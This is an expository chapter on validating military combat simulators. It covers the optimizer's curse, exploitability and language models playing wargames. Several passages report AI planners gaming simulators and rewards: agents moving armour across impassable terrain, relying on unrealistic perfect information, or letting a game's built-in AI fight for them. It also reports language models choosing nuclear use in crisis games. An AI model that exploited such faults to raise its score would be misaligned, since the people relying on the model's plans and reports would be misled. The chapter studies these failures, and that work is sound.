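Hodges accepted that most of the central combat models would never be adequately validated, and asked what people could properly do with them. He called a model "bad" if data contradicted it, if it was grossly implausible in some respect, or if no data supported or contradicted it. He found six legitimate uses for such models, each with its own kind of check.

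| Use | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Summarising where an air force keeps its spare parts | The program reads and adds the data correctly |
| Part of an automatic system | Scheduling repairs with a false theory of how parts fail | The repairs go better in practice |
| An argument from a favourable case | Rejecting a weapon that fails even in easy simulated conditions | Real conditions are harder for the weapon |
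| An aid to thinking | Suggesting a plan that nobody had considered | Evidence from outside the model supports the plan |
| Selling an idea | An architect's scale model | The model illustrates the idea, and the benefits are real |
| Training | Practising against an unrealistically skilled enemy | Trainees learn the intended behaviour |

The argument from a favourable case is the most useful of these for judging weapons. In JANUS, an Army combat simulation, new weapons worked as advertised and nothing went wrong by accident. A weapon that did badly there would probably do worse in a war, so an analyst could use JANUS to reject it, but not to justify buying a weapon that did well. The argument fails if the simulation is easier than war in some ways and harder in others.

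Hodges was strict about models as aids to thinking. He imagined researchers preparing briefing charts with blanks for the numbers and paying his 15-year-old nephew to fill them in. They would throw away any set of numbers they couldn't explain. With the sets that remained, they would be in the same logical position as if a combat model had produced the numbers: they would have a suggestion, and would have to look elsewhere to find out whether it was true. This is unfair to a model with well-tested parts, but not to an analyst whose only check is whether the output looks reasonable. Hodges later wrote a framework for model validation with James Dewar, which they called *Is it you or your model talking?*

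Hodges's list doesn't include ranking plans, which is how the staff in the earlier example would use the simulator. They could use an unvalidated simulator to find an air-campaign plan or to reject one that failed even under assumptions that favored it, but they would need other evidence to choose the best of the three.

### Comparing options and exploring assumptions

Defenders of campaign models can argue that commanders have to choose a plan anyway, and that commanders' intuition is unvalidated too. Others can at least question a model's assumptions. A model may also compare two options correctly even if its forecast for each is wrong, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. If a simulator overstates truck speeds by 10% on every road, it may still show which of two routes is quicker.

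A model's errors cancel in a comparison only if they affect both options equally. Davis and Blumenthal gave a case where they didn't. Some officers and analysts thought the A-10 attack aircraft should be the first type cut, and others thought it should be the last. Theatre-level simulations couldn't settle the dispute, because most or all of them left out known effects of air power. Different simulations left out different effects, so the comparison depended on which model the analyst ran.

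A better defence is exploratory analysis, in which analysts run a model under many assumptions and look for conclusions that hold under most of them. It suits cases where the validity of a model or its data may be "massively uncertain" (Bigelow and Davis, 2003, *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*). Bankes developed his account of it in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992) while working on how to measure the value of intelligence and electronic warfare.

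In the tank battle example, green has 1,000 tanks and red has 2,000. Green can fight them all at once, or wait until they separate into two groups and fight one group at a time. Nobody knows how much better the green tanks are, or whether Lanchester's square law or his linear law is closer to the truth. The table shows which side wins in each case and how many of its tanks survive.

| Effectiveness of a green tank (red = 1) | Square law, all at once | Square law, one group at a time | Linear law, either way |
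|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Red wins | Red wins | Red wins |
| 3 | Red wins, 1,000 left | Green wins, 577 left | Green wins, 333 left |
| 5 | Green wins, 447 left | Green wins, 775 left | Green wins, 600 left |

The forecasts differ on who wins, but in all of them green never does worse by fighting one group at a time. The staff can therefore prefer that plan even though the data from Kursk and the Ardennes don't show which law is right.

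Analysts can treat morale and command in the same way, by trying a range of values for how hard each side fights. *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S* (Davis, 2010) argues for including such factors even though critics think they make a model less rigorous. A model that leaves morale out still makes a guess about it, because it treats both sides as equally willing to fight.

Exploration, like varying the range of an enemy missile, covers only the assumptions that somebody thinks to vary. Suppose that while green waits for the red tanks to separate, red adds 1,000 more to the second group. If a green tank is three times as effective and the square law holds, green now loses, and red has 1,414 tanks left instead of the 1,000 it would have had if green had attacked at once. None of the cases in the table includes reinforcements, so the staff would still choose to wait.

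## How an AI planner exploits errors in a simulator

When a staff writes three plans by hand and runs them through a simulator, the simulator's errors will help some plans and hurt others. An AI planner may try thousands of plans and keep the one with the best score. A plan can score well because it is good or because the simulator is wrong in its favour, and the planner can't distinguish the two cases. A simulator exploit is a plan or tactic that scores well only because of a fidelity gap.

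### Why the winning plan disappoints

Suppose the true loss rate is 8 aircraft per 1,000 sorties under every possible plan for the air campaign. The simulator is right on average, but it has a different systematic error for each plan. These errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation, s, of 1 aircraft per 1,000 sorties. A planner that picks the plan with the lowest simulated losses will tend to pick one whose losses the simulator greatly underestimates. The more plans it tries, the larger the underestimate is likely to be.

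| Plans tried | Average error in the winner's favour | Simulated losses of the winner | Real losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.85s | 7.2 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 6.5 | 8 |
| 100 | 2.5s | 5.5 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9s | 3.1 | 8 |

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures for three and ten options. The last two rows follow from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). The formula puts the highest of n normal draws, on average, about (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean.

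All the plans in this example are equally good, so the choice of plan does no harm. But a commander who reads 3.1 may approve a campaign that he would have rejected if he had read 8.

If some plans are better than others, the errors can also give a worse plan the highest score. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. They find that the best option gets the highest score 73% of the time, and that the top-scoring option's score exceeds its true value by 0.54 standard deviations on average. The original paper gave this average as 0.22 because of an error in its simulation.

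Running each plan 500 times instead of once doesn't remove these errors, because extra runs reduce only the noise.

In practice, errors are rarely independent, which can make the curse milder. An error that affects every plan equally cancels out when the plans are compared. A planner that tries a million small variations on one idea gets far fewer than a million independent errors.

Real errors don't have to follow a normal curve either, which can make the curse much worse. A simulator might be accurate for nearly every plan, but one plan in 100,000 might use a route where a fault in the terrain data stops enemy radars from working. A staff with three plans has about a 0.003% chance of including such a route. A planner that tries a million plans at random is almost certain to find one, and it will rank that plan first. Reinforcement learning may need fewer attempts, because it returns to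 whatever has scored well and tries variations on it.

### How small errors build up over a campaign

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, shows how small errors at each step can add up to a large error in a plan's value. The lemma comes from reinforcement learning, where a plan's value is its expected total reward, with each step's reward between 0 and 1 and later rewards discounted by γ.

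Two numbers describe the simulator's accuracy. The first, ε_R, is the largest error in the expected reward for any step. The second, ε_T, is the largest total error in the transition probabilities for any situation. For example, if a bombed radar has a 50% chance of surviving and the simulator makes it 51%, survival is 0.01 too likely and destruction 0.01 too unlikely, so the total error in that situation is 0.02.

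Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the standard form:

error in a plan's value ≤ ε_R ÷ (1 − γ) + γε_T ÷ [2(1 − γ)²]

With γ = 0.99, a plan that earned the full reward at every step would be worth 100. If the simulated rewards are exactly right and ε_T is 0.02, the formula allows an error of up to 99, so it guarantees almost nothing. Lobel and Parr show that it is too pessimistic, because it lets more than 100% of the probability go astray over time. Their own limit is

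1 ÷ (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) ÷ [1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)]

which comes to about 50 for the same figures. They prove that no lower limit is possible by constructing a case that reaches it.

A military version of that case is a supply route that stays open forever in the simulator and earns 1 point a day, for a discounted value of 100 points. The real route has a 1% chance each day of closing for good, so it is worth about 50. Testers could easily miss the difference because they would have to watch the route for about 300 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it close.

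In the worst case, a planner trained in a simulator could choose a plan that is worse than the best one by almost twice the simulator's scoring error. For example, if the simulator scores the best plan 50 points too low and another plan 50 points too high, the planner could choose the second plan even though it is almost 100 points worse. In practice many errors cancel, but a planner that searches for high scores tends to choose plans in which the errors add up.

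The lemma also assumes that the simulator's error is small in every situation. A validation team can't check every situation, so it samples the ones it expects, such as the altitudes and jamming levels in the staff's three plans. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure*, a 2015 paper, has a version of the lemma that requires the simulator to be accurate only in the situations a given plan leads to. The limit in this version is δT + εT², where T is the number of steps, ε is the simulator's error in the situations where it is accurate, and δ is the probability that the plan leads outside them.

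For a ten-day campaign in hourly steps, T is 240. Assume the simulator is perfect in all the conditions the team tested, so ε is zero. If a staff officer's plan has a 1% chance of leaving those conditions, its score can be wrong by at most 2.4 points out of 240. If the AI planner's plan has an 80% chance of leaving them, its score can be wrong by as much as 192 points, even though the simulator and its validation report are the same.

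The same problem affects simulators that learn their transition probabilities from data. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the error in these simulators also grows with the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that produced the data. Military exercise data come from human commanders, who share a doctrine and many habits. A simulator that learned from these data could be accurate for a conventional attack but badly wrong about anything a trained officer would not try.

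### Simulator exploits and badly chosen rewards

An AI planner can also produce a bad plan in a perfect simulator if people have given it the wrong reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems and treats these two problems separately. In some cases, the system did what its task literally specified but not what the developers intended. In others, it broke a limit that the developers thought their training environment imposed.

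Comparing the simulated outcome with what would happen if a real force carried out the plan shows whether the reward or the simulator is at fault. If events would go as simulated but the commander would find the result unacceptable, the reward is at fault. This may be the case when a planner sacrifices a battalion to gain two points. If events would go differently, as when the plan marches a battalion through a lake, the simulator is at fault.

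The two problems need different remedies. Modeling the lake more accurately won't stop the planner from sacrificing the battalion. The planner will also keep using the lake under a larger penalty for casualties, because its soldiers appear to be safe there.

Developers sometimes represent a physical limit as a penalty in the reward. In Corbett's squad simulation, the agent loses 0.002 points for colliding with an obstacle and earns 0.45 for killing an enemy soldier, so it would take 225 collisions to cancel out one kill. If the simulator also let soldiers pass through walls, this penalty would be too small to stop them.

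### Where exploits come from

Simulator exploits have four main sources.

| Source | What is wrong with the simulator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broken physics | It miscalculates the effect of an action | A missile flies 40 kilometres at any launch height |
| Missing constraints | It allows an action that is impossible or forbidden | Tanks drive across a ravine |
| Missing costs | It leaves out what an action uses up or puts at risk | Aircraft circle for hours without burning fuel |
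| Unrealistic information | Units know things that they could not find out in time | A pilot always knows the enemy's exact position and speed |

Broken physics is the easiest error to find by comparing the simulator with live tests, because testers can measure quantities such as a missile's range. Verification should catch a constraint that is missing because of a programming mistake, but only validation can catch one that the developer never wrote down. Unmodelled resource use is harder to notice, because each minute of a simulated patrol can look realistic even if the aircraft should have run out of fuel an hour earlier. To find unrealistic information, a reviewer can start with the list of the planner's inputs and ask how a real headquarters would obtain each one.

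One exploit can have several sources, and the recorded cases are often hard to classify because developers seldom publish the details. Most of these cases come from small battles. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning worked in small combat simulations but did poorly in larger ones. Campaign simulators may therefore lack published exploits only because few planners have been good enough to find them.

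### Armour across impassable ground

The clearest military example comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes training AI commanders for TigerClaw, a scenario in which a brigade attacks across a wadi (a desert watercourse) that has only a few crossing points. The researchers built one version of the scenario in the computer game StarCraft II and another in OpSim, a military simulator.

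In the StarCraft version, the team gave the game's science-fiction units military symbols and new ranges, speeds and weapons. The team took the weapon ranges from public sources but estimated how much damage each unit could inflict and survive, choosing values that would make the battle challenging for both sides. This is sensible for a game, but it gave no strong reason to expect realistic losses. After 8,000 simulated battles against the game's built-in opponent, the AI commander scored slightly better than a human player and lost fewer units. The comparison used 100 battles by the AI and 10 by the human.

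The OpSim agent trained on 212,000 simulated battles in 44 hours. A full-length battle represents eight hours of fighting, so that many would have taken about 190 years in real time. The team then compared the agent with OpSim's own commander, which follows rules that military experts wrote from doctrine. With the agent in command, average Blue losses in 100 test battles fell from about 4 units to 0.4, and Red losses rose from 5.4 to 8.4. The agent had learned to fight only with its armour companies (Abrams tanks) and fighting infantry companies (Bradley fighting vehicles), and to keep its more vulnerable units away from the enemy.

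That may be a good tactic, since the strongest units are the most likely to survive. But a real brigade might need some of the units the agent held back, for instance to scout ahead or supply the tanks. If OpSim understates what a force loses by fighting without them, the agent's tenfold reduction in losses is partly an exploit. Goecks and colleagues compare the agent only with another commander in the same simulator, so their figures can't show whether any of the reduction is an exploit.

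The paper reports one definite exploit, in which an agent in early experiments found a fault that let armoured units cross impassable terrain. It doesn't identify which of the two simulators had the fault. If it was the StarCraft version, the reward would have encouraged the agent to use the shortcut, because each crossing of the wadi earned 10 points, as much as destroying an enemy unit.

The team found that such exploits often go unnoticed during training and are found only when somebody carefully examines what the agent has learned. The score doesn't reveal them, because it rises whether the agent finds an exploit or learns a good tactic. Nobody could watch all 212,000 battles either, since at ten minutes each that would take one officer about 17 years of full-time work.

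Goecks and colleagues also see a benefit, since an agent that finds a fault gives the developers a chance to repair it. This only works if somebody recognises the fault. An enemy that is slightly too slow to return fire is harder to notice than tanks on impassable ground, which are easy to see on a map.

Dharna and colleagues describe another missing constraint in StarCraft II. Agents learned to leave the area where they were supposed to be in control, and the game's built-in AI then fought for them.

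### Information that no pilot has

In August 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. This was the last event of the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA sponsored and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory organised. Eight teams had trained agents in the same simulator. The winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16–4 in the final before it faced the pilot. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the organisers' account.

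Five wins in a row are good evidence that the agent was better than Banger in that simulator, because an evenly matched pilot would lose all five only about 3% of the time. They don't show how much better it was, because an agent that won 70% of its fights would still sweep a five-fight match about one time in six.

Afterwards, people argued about how the agent had won. It ended most of the fights by flying straight at its opponent and firing accurately as the two aircraft met. US Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because of the risk of collision, so pilots get little practice in making or avoiding them. Critics said that no sensible pilot would use this tactic. The agent's defenders replied that an enemy wouldn't follow American safety rules, and that an agent that took the risk was a realistic opponent.

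The defenders have a point about the rule, which protects pilots in training and doesn't describe what an aircraft can do. A simulator that permits head-on attacks is a more realistic model of war than one that forbids them, but it also needs to model the risk of the attack realistically. A pilot who flies at an enemy may be killed by a collision or debris, while a simulated agent loses at most some points.

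The objection about information is stronger. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had "perfect state information", meaning exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and movements, and call this unrealistic. Neither a human pilot nor an agent would have such exact information in a real fight. The organisers tried to be fair to Banger by showing him matching information in a virtual-reality headset, but a person has to read the numbers from a display, while a computer can use them many times a second.

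In a head-on shot from 900 metres, an error of one degree in the direction of the target moves the aim point by about 16 metres, roughly the length of an F-16. Two aircraft each flying at 200 metres a second close that distance in just over two seconds. An agent with exact coordinates can aim almost perfectly in that time, but one that had to rely on a radar and cameras might miss often enough to make the head-on attack a poor choice. The trials could not show whether such an agent would miss that often.

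The contest may also have favoured exploits. Each team trained and competed in the same simulator, so a team whose agent exploited the simulator's peculiarities had an advantage over one that prepared for real flight. When an armed force picks the highest-scoring of eight planners in one simulator, the optimizer's curse applies to the choice of planner as well as the choice of plan.

### Plans that cost too little

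The best-known early case of a program exploiting the rules of a wargame is Eurisko, which the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered in a tournament in 1981. The game, Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, gives each player a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated thousands of battles between them and looked for general rules about what worked. Lenat reviewed the results and discarded poor ideas, and later claimed about 60% of the credit for himself.

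Accounts from the time describe Eurisko's fleet as 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, when rivals typically brought about 20. Lenat later recalled small ships with almost no defences, so the details are uncertain, but in either version the fleet relied on numbers instead of speed. It won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again, this time by destroying its own damaged ships because they slowed the rest of the fleet. The organisers then threatened to end the tournament if Lenat entered a third time, and he withdrew.

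Eurisko's plans worked exactly as its simulations predicted, because the simulations and the tournament used the same rules. The plans become exploits only if someone treats the game as a model of naval war. An admiral who sank his own damaged ships would lose their crews and probably the loyalty of his other crews, but the game penalized neither loss. When an AI planner is trained and tested in the same military simulator, a high test score likewise confirms that it has learned the simulator's rules, including the wrong ones.

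A British project shows how difficult it can be to notice that a simulator has left out an action's drawbacks. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, by Chance, Pender and colleagues, describes a planner that looks for ways an enemy could defeat a British plan. The engineering firm Frazer-Nash built it for Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. The planner controlled the Red side in two scenarios, each in a different simulator.

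One scenario was a coastal defence in Command: Modern Operations, a commercial simulator with detailed weapons data, and Red won 85% of 500 test runs. The other was an air attack on armoured columns heading for two bridges, run in RET, Frazer-Nash's own simpler simulator. After 17,587 training episodes, the planner won 91% of 200 test runs in RET, compared with 27% for a human-written plan. With 200 runs, the 91% could be off by about 4 percentage points through chance, and by far more through systematic error.

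RET leaves out fuel, maintenance, fatigue and morale, and its aircraft and missiles are generic. In the winning plan, Red's aircraft waited at the maximum range of Blue's air defences until all those assigned to attack the defences could strike together. This might be an excellent tactic, but in RET waiting uses no fuel and tires no pilots. RET also models a missile's range as a fixed sphere, so an aircraft just outside it is safe. A real pilot would not know the limit so precisely, and the missile's reach would vary with the target's speed and course.

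The team did take some steps towards realism. A military adviser helped write both scenarios, and the developers built heatmaps of where each unit went and a tool for replaying battles. These showed, for example, that Red's fighters had learned to protect a satellite ground station because it supplied information about Blue. Such tools make a plan easier to understand, but while they can show that the aircraft waited at the edge of the missiles' range, they can't show whether real aircraft could have done so.

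Chance and colleagues recommend using RET alongside a richer simulator such as Command, but they report no test of the winning air plan in Command and no comparison of either simulator with live data. The 91% therefore measures how well the planner plays RET. They also note that a real enemy commander might find the planner's risks unacceptable, but that a British commander should still prepare for them. Using an unvalidated simulator for this is reasonable, as long as the staff treats the plan as a suggestion and doesn't move its air defences because of the 91%.

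### Military cases from 2025 and 2026

Recent public work on military planners describes many possible fidelity gaps but few confirmed exploits. Corbett's agent, from November 2026, receives only its own coordinates and those of its objective, which can be an enemy squad. If the coordinates are always correct in training, the agent has no reason to learn to search for the enemy. The simulator also has no reconnaissance, so the agent could not send two soldiers ahead even if that were the best choice. Corbett reports no exploit, but the evaluation covers early experiments with a single type of mission.

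Cyber defence offers a more detailed example of what a score can hide. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examines two agents from CAGE Challenge 2, a contest to defend a simulated computer network against scripted attackers, by tracking what each action changed in the network. The agents usually removed an intruder within one or two time steps, but some important actions had no effect between 40% and 99% of the time.

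An ineffective action isn't necessarily an exploit. It may be harmless behavior that the reward didn't discourage. On a real network, though, needlessly restoring a computer from a backup could interrupt somebody's work. Claypoole and colleagues question the contest's realism and say that a later edition, CAGE Challenge 4, addressed some of their concerns.

Researchers may be finding few exploits because they rarely look for them. A typical paper compares the planner's win rate with a scripted commander's. Claypoole and colleagues had to simplify the record of each battle and follow individual events before they could see which actions worked. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2020 that trust in AI mission planning would require more exhaustive testing and fundamental advances in verifying algorithms.

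### Telling an exploit from a discovery

A surprising plan may be a discovery. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaGo played Move 37, which broke the conventions of expert play. David Silver, who helped create AlphaGo, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and human players have since adopted the idea.

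Experts who were surprised by AlphaGo's Move 37 did not need to ask whether it exploited a simulator error, because the rules of Go are the same in the computer and on the board. A military simulation's rules differ from those of real war, so a plan that surprises experts may have found a weakness in their doctrine or in the software. Rejecting every strange plan would discard the discoveries that are a large part of the reason for using an AI planner, but accepting strange plans because they score well would let in the exploits.

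The disagreement can become bitter even when the planner is human, as it did over Millennium Challenge 2002. US Joint Forces Command ran the exercise that July and August with about 13,500 participants, a $250 million budget, and both live forces and linked simulations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. He expected the American side, Blue, to strike first, so he attacked as soon as its fleet came within range.

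Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier instead of radio, which Blue could intercept. Red then launched missiles from land, ships and aircraft while boats full of explosives headed for the fleet. The attack overwhelmed the simulated defences within minutes. It sank 16 ships, or 19 in some accounts, including an aircraft carrier, and might have killed 20,000 people in a real war.

The controllers put the ships back in the game and continued. According to Van Riper, they then told him to expose his air defences and forbade him to shoot at aircraft carrying Blue's troops. He gave up his command partway through and complained that the exercise, which was meant to test new ideas about warfare, had been scripted to confirm them.

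General William Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, defended the decision to restore the fleet on the grounds that thousands of live troops, available only for a limited time, were waiting to practise a landing that needed it. Other defenders blamed the simulation, saying that peacetime restrictions on the live ships had placed the simulated fleet closer to shore than an admiral would have taken it, and that the fleet's missile defences had not worked properly in the software. Some later critics also claim that the couriers' messages arrived as quickly as radio messages.

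Kernan had a good reason to restore the fleet, but that reason doesn't show whether the attack was realistic. The command later acknowledged in its own report that the controllers had restricted Red so much that the outcome was scripted, so Blue's eventual victory is not evidence that its ideas worked.

It is harder to say whether Van Riper had made a discovery, because no real attack has shown how a whole fleet would cope with dozens of missiles and boats at once. Small boats were a real threat. In October 2000, two men in a boat full of explosives killed 17 sailors aboard the destroyer USS Cole, but the ship was refuelling in a Yemeni harbour and its crew was not expecting an attack.

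Analysts could have tested the objections by rerunning the battle with the fleet farther from shore, working defences and realistic courier delays. If Red still sank most of the fleet, the Navy would have had good reason to worry. If the attack failed once messages took an hour to arrive, its original success would have depended on unrealistically fast couriers. No such rerun appears to be public.

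Van Riper could explain why he expected his attack to work, which gave his critics specific claims to dispute. A reinforcement learning policy is a large set of numbers with no accompanying explanation. Chance and colleagues had to infer from heatmaps why their fighters were guarding a ground station in a battle that lasted only one simulated hour. For a ten-day campaign with hundreds of units, a staff would have to work out which of the simulator's rules the plan depended on before it could ask whether those rules hold in war.

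## Representing the enemy and human decisions

Many of the rules a winning plan depends on govern the enemy's decisions. A simulator with accurate missiles, radars and terrain can still rank plans wrongly if its enemy commander makes choices a real one wouldn't. Developers have five main ways to supply an opponent.

| Opponent | What goes in | What comes out | A possible check | How a planner could overfit |
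|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | The enemy's doctrine, as if-then rules | The same response to the same conditions | Comparison with the enemy's manuals, exercises and past battles | It learns what triggers a bad response |
| Human player | A briefing, forces and objectives | Decisions, usually with reasons | Whether several experts on the enemy decide alike | It learns the habits of a few players |
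| Self-play | The simulator's rules and a reward for each side | An opponent about as skilled as the planner | Games against people and unfamiliar programs | Both copies share the same blind spots |
| Game solving | Each side's options and the value of every outcome | A mix of options that limits the worst result | Evidence for the values and a search for missing options | It relies on the enemy having only the listed options |
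| Language model | A role, a scenario and instructions | Orders, with an explanation in words | Comparison with experts and past crises | It learns the model's favourite moves |

When a script controls the enemy, an officer can check each of its rules against the enemy's manual. But a planner that runs thousands of battles can learn to exploit those rules. For example, if a rule sends Red's reserve to any river crossing that Blue attempts, the planner can send one truck across to draw the reserve away, then attack somewhere else with Blue's main force.

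A human player would probably ignore the truck. But Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, notes that using experts to play the enemy takes a lot of resources, is hard to scale, and depends on the available analysts and their biases. An American officer playing a Chinese general is also a model of that general, and that model has usually not been validated.

### A plan that beats only the script

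Suppose Blue can attack in the north or the south, and Red has enough mobile air defences to protect only one. The table shows Blue's chance of success.

| | Red defends the north | Red defends the south |
|---|---|---|
| Blue attacks in the north | 40% | 70% |
| Blue attacks in the south | 90% | 20% |

Red's doctrine favours the north, so the scripted Red force always defends there. A planner trained against this script learns to attack in the south, where it succeeds 90% of the time. If a Red commander expects this and moves the air defences south, the same plan succeeds only 20% of the time.

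Blue can do better by being unpredictable. If it attacks in the north with a probability of 70% and in the south with a probability of 30%, its chance of success is 55% wherever Red defends:

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 90 = 55

0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55

Blue can't guarantee more than this, because Red can hold it to 55% by defending each side half the time. Game theorists call this figure the value of the game. The exploitability of a plan is how much an opponent gains by choosing the best response to it:

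exploitability = value of the game − Blue's result against the best response

Always attacking in the south has an exploitability of 55 − 20 = 35 points, compared with 15 for always attacking in the north and zero for the 70–30 mix. But a test against the script ranks the southern attack first, even though it is the most exploitable plan, because it scores 90% and the mix scores 55%.

Adding a second script that always defends the south would fix the test only if the testers looked at each plan's worst result or let an opponent search for the best response to each plan. If they averaged the results, every plan would score 55%.

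In a large simulation nobody can list every response. Testers can instead freeze the planner, train a second AI to beat it, and measure how far the planner's score falls. That drop can underestimate exploitability, because a better opponent might find a better response. The test also covers only responses the simulator allows. The 55% guarantee therefore means little if the real Red can bomb Blue's airfield before the attack and the simulated Red can't.

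### Self-play and solved games

In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself. Simple versions can repeat the same cycle of choices without settling. In the example, Blue attacks in the south, so Red moves south. Blue then switches to the north, Red follows, and Blue returns to the south. If each side instead responds to the average of the other's past choices, those averages gradually approach the best mixes, which are 70–30 for Blue and 50–50 for Red.

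Self-play has become very effective even when the players can't see everything. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos, a program from four American universities, learned Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces from each other. It played 163 million games against itself and then beat a four-time world champion 15–1, with four draws. A second neural network estimated the identity of each hidden piece. This result weakens the objection that game-playing programs need perfect information, which the agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials had.

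In Stratego, both players want to capture the other's flag, but in a military simulator somebody has to decide what Red wants. If the developers reward Red for shooting down aircraft, and the real enemy would rather preserve its missiles until a ceasefire, self-play will produce a skilled commander with the wrong aims. The two copies of the planner will also share any simulator exploit. If both can drive tanks over impassable ground, each will learn to defend against the other's impossible attacks, and the battle may look well balanced.

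Game-solving methods calculate good mixes from the options and their values. A campaign has too many options to list, so developers have to group similar ones or search only part of the game. The result also depends on the simulator that supplied the values. If an attack on the undefended south really succeeds 50% of the time instead of 90%, the 70–30 mix guarantees only a 43% chance of success.

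A very strong opponent is useful for finding a plan's weaknesses but may be a poor forecast of what the enemy will do, so its suitability depends on the intended use. If Red would in fact follow its doctrine and defend the north, a staff that chose the 70–30 mix would have a 55% chance of success instead of the 90% it could have had.

### Language models as commanders

A language model can make diplomatic and economic moves as well as military ones, and it can play without anyone writing rules for each situation. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, has built a platform on which language models play open-ended wargames (*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, 2025). League and Dawson point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours, while human players need months to complete dozens.

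Wolfe's experiment is a detailed public test of a language model as a foreign adversary. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from NATO countries. The crisis began with a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and the game's five turns covered about 24 hours. The prompt weighted Russian institutions, with Putin's regime highest, and penalised moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home.

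The attachés and outside experts on Russia then judged whether the AI had behaved plausibly. They recognised much of its behaviour. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned Arctic oil exports and released staged footage. But they found the AI too rational. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons, and it raised the pressure in measured steps whatever NATO did, whereas Russia has swung between restraint and sudden, disproportionate action.

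Wolfe partly blames the prompt, which rewarded caution, and recommends adding a profile of the leader's personality and some calibrated unpredictability. These changes could make the AI more realistic, but if the developers adjust it until the experts approve, the experts' approval can no longer validate it. As with missile firings, the developers would need fresh evidence, such as a new crisis and a new panel.

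*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with MBA students who had the same briefings and choices in four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each question had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time. The low agreement could also mean that the students were unpredictable, and they weren't military commanders.

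*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models played the same wargame, a US–China crisis near Taiwan. A statistical test found no significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the experts in how often they chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 teams, the test could have missed fairly large differences. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon pick targets.

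The researchers also gave the simulated players personalities, but even describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. At a minimum, a simulated cautious general has to make different decisions from a reckless one, or the persona adds nothing. Newer models may do better, and developers can easily check this before using one.

Language models can also be predictable in ways that a planner could learn. In the game Colonel Blotto, two players divide a fixed force among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a version in which players divided campaign trips among states. Humans beat the language models, whose choices bunched together. Many of the models' allocations were just below about 10 to 12 trips, and far fewer were larger. A planner trained against such an enemy would learn to send 13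 units wherever it expected 12, but this would fail against an enemy with different habits.

### Does escalation come from the model or the game?

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected their AI players to start a nuclear war. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a disputed border and let the players set their own aims. The crisis ended without war, although it included some nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, the players again ended the crisis without war. In a third version, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

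They suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the model. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players could write any move they liked, whereas players in many earlier experiments chose from a menu. They acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Each model was a player only 14 times, so these percentages represent 12, 11 and 9 cases, and the differences could easily be due to chance. No model chose any of the eight actions that made a concession.

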